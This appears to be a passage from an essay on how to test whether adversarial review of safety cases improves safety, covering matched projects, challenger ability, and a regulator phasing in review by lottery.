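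Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for studies like theirs or that senior managers would approve two versions of the same expensive safety work. Matched projects avoid the duplication but have other problems. Companies that volunteer to have a stranger attack their safety case are probably more open to criticism than others. Challengers differ in ability, so researchers would need to measure that ability first, perhaps with planted gaps. An engineer who has worked on a challenged project may carry the habit to her next project, which might be in another condition. Staff may also report more hazards in service after a hard review because they have learned to notice them, which would make the review look less effective than it was. The search at release helps with this last problem because the same team examines every product.

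The answer might also differ between systems. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to the software for an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes but would reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Adversarial review might likewise matter more for a new kind of AI model than for a new version of a familiar pump.

They consider case studies more practical than experiments, and observing a few reviews closely would at least show whether safety-case authors start looking for hazards or rehearsing answers. A regulator that had already decided to require adversarial review could do something between a case study and an experiment by phasing the requirement in by lottery, with some applicants facing a challenger at the test-planning stage and others at the end. The regulator would already hold the documents and receive the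 incident reports, so most of the extra cost would be for the challengers, whom it was going to require anyway.
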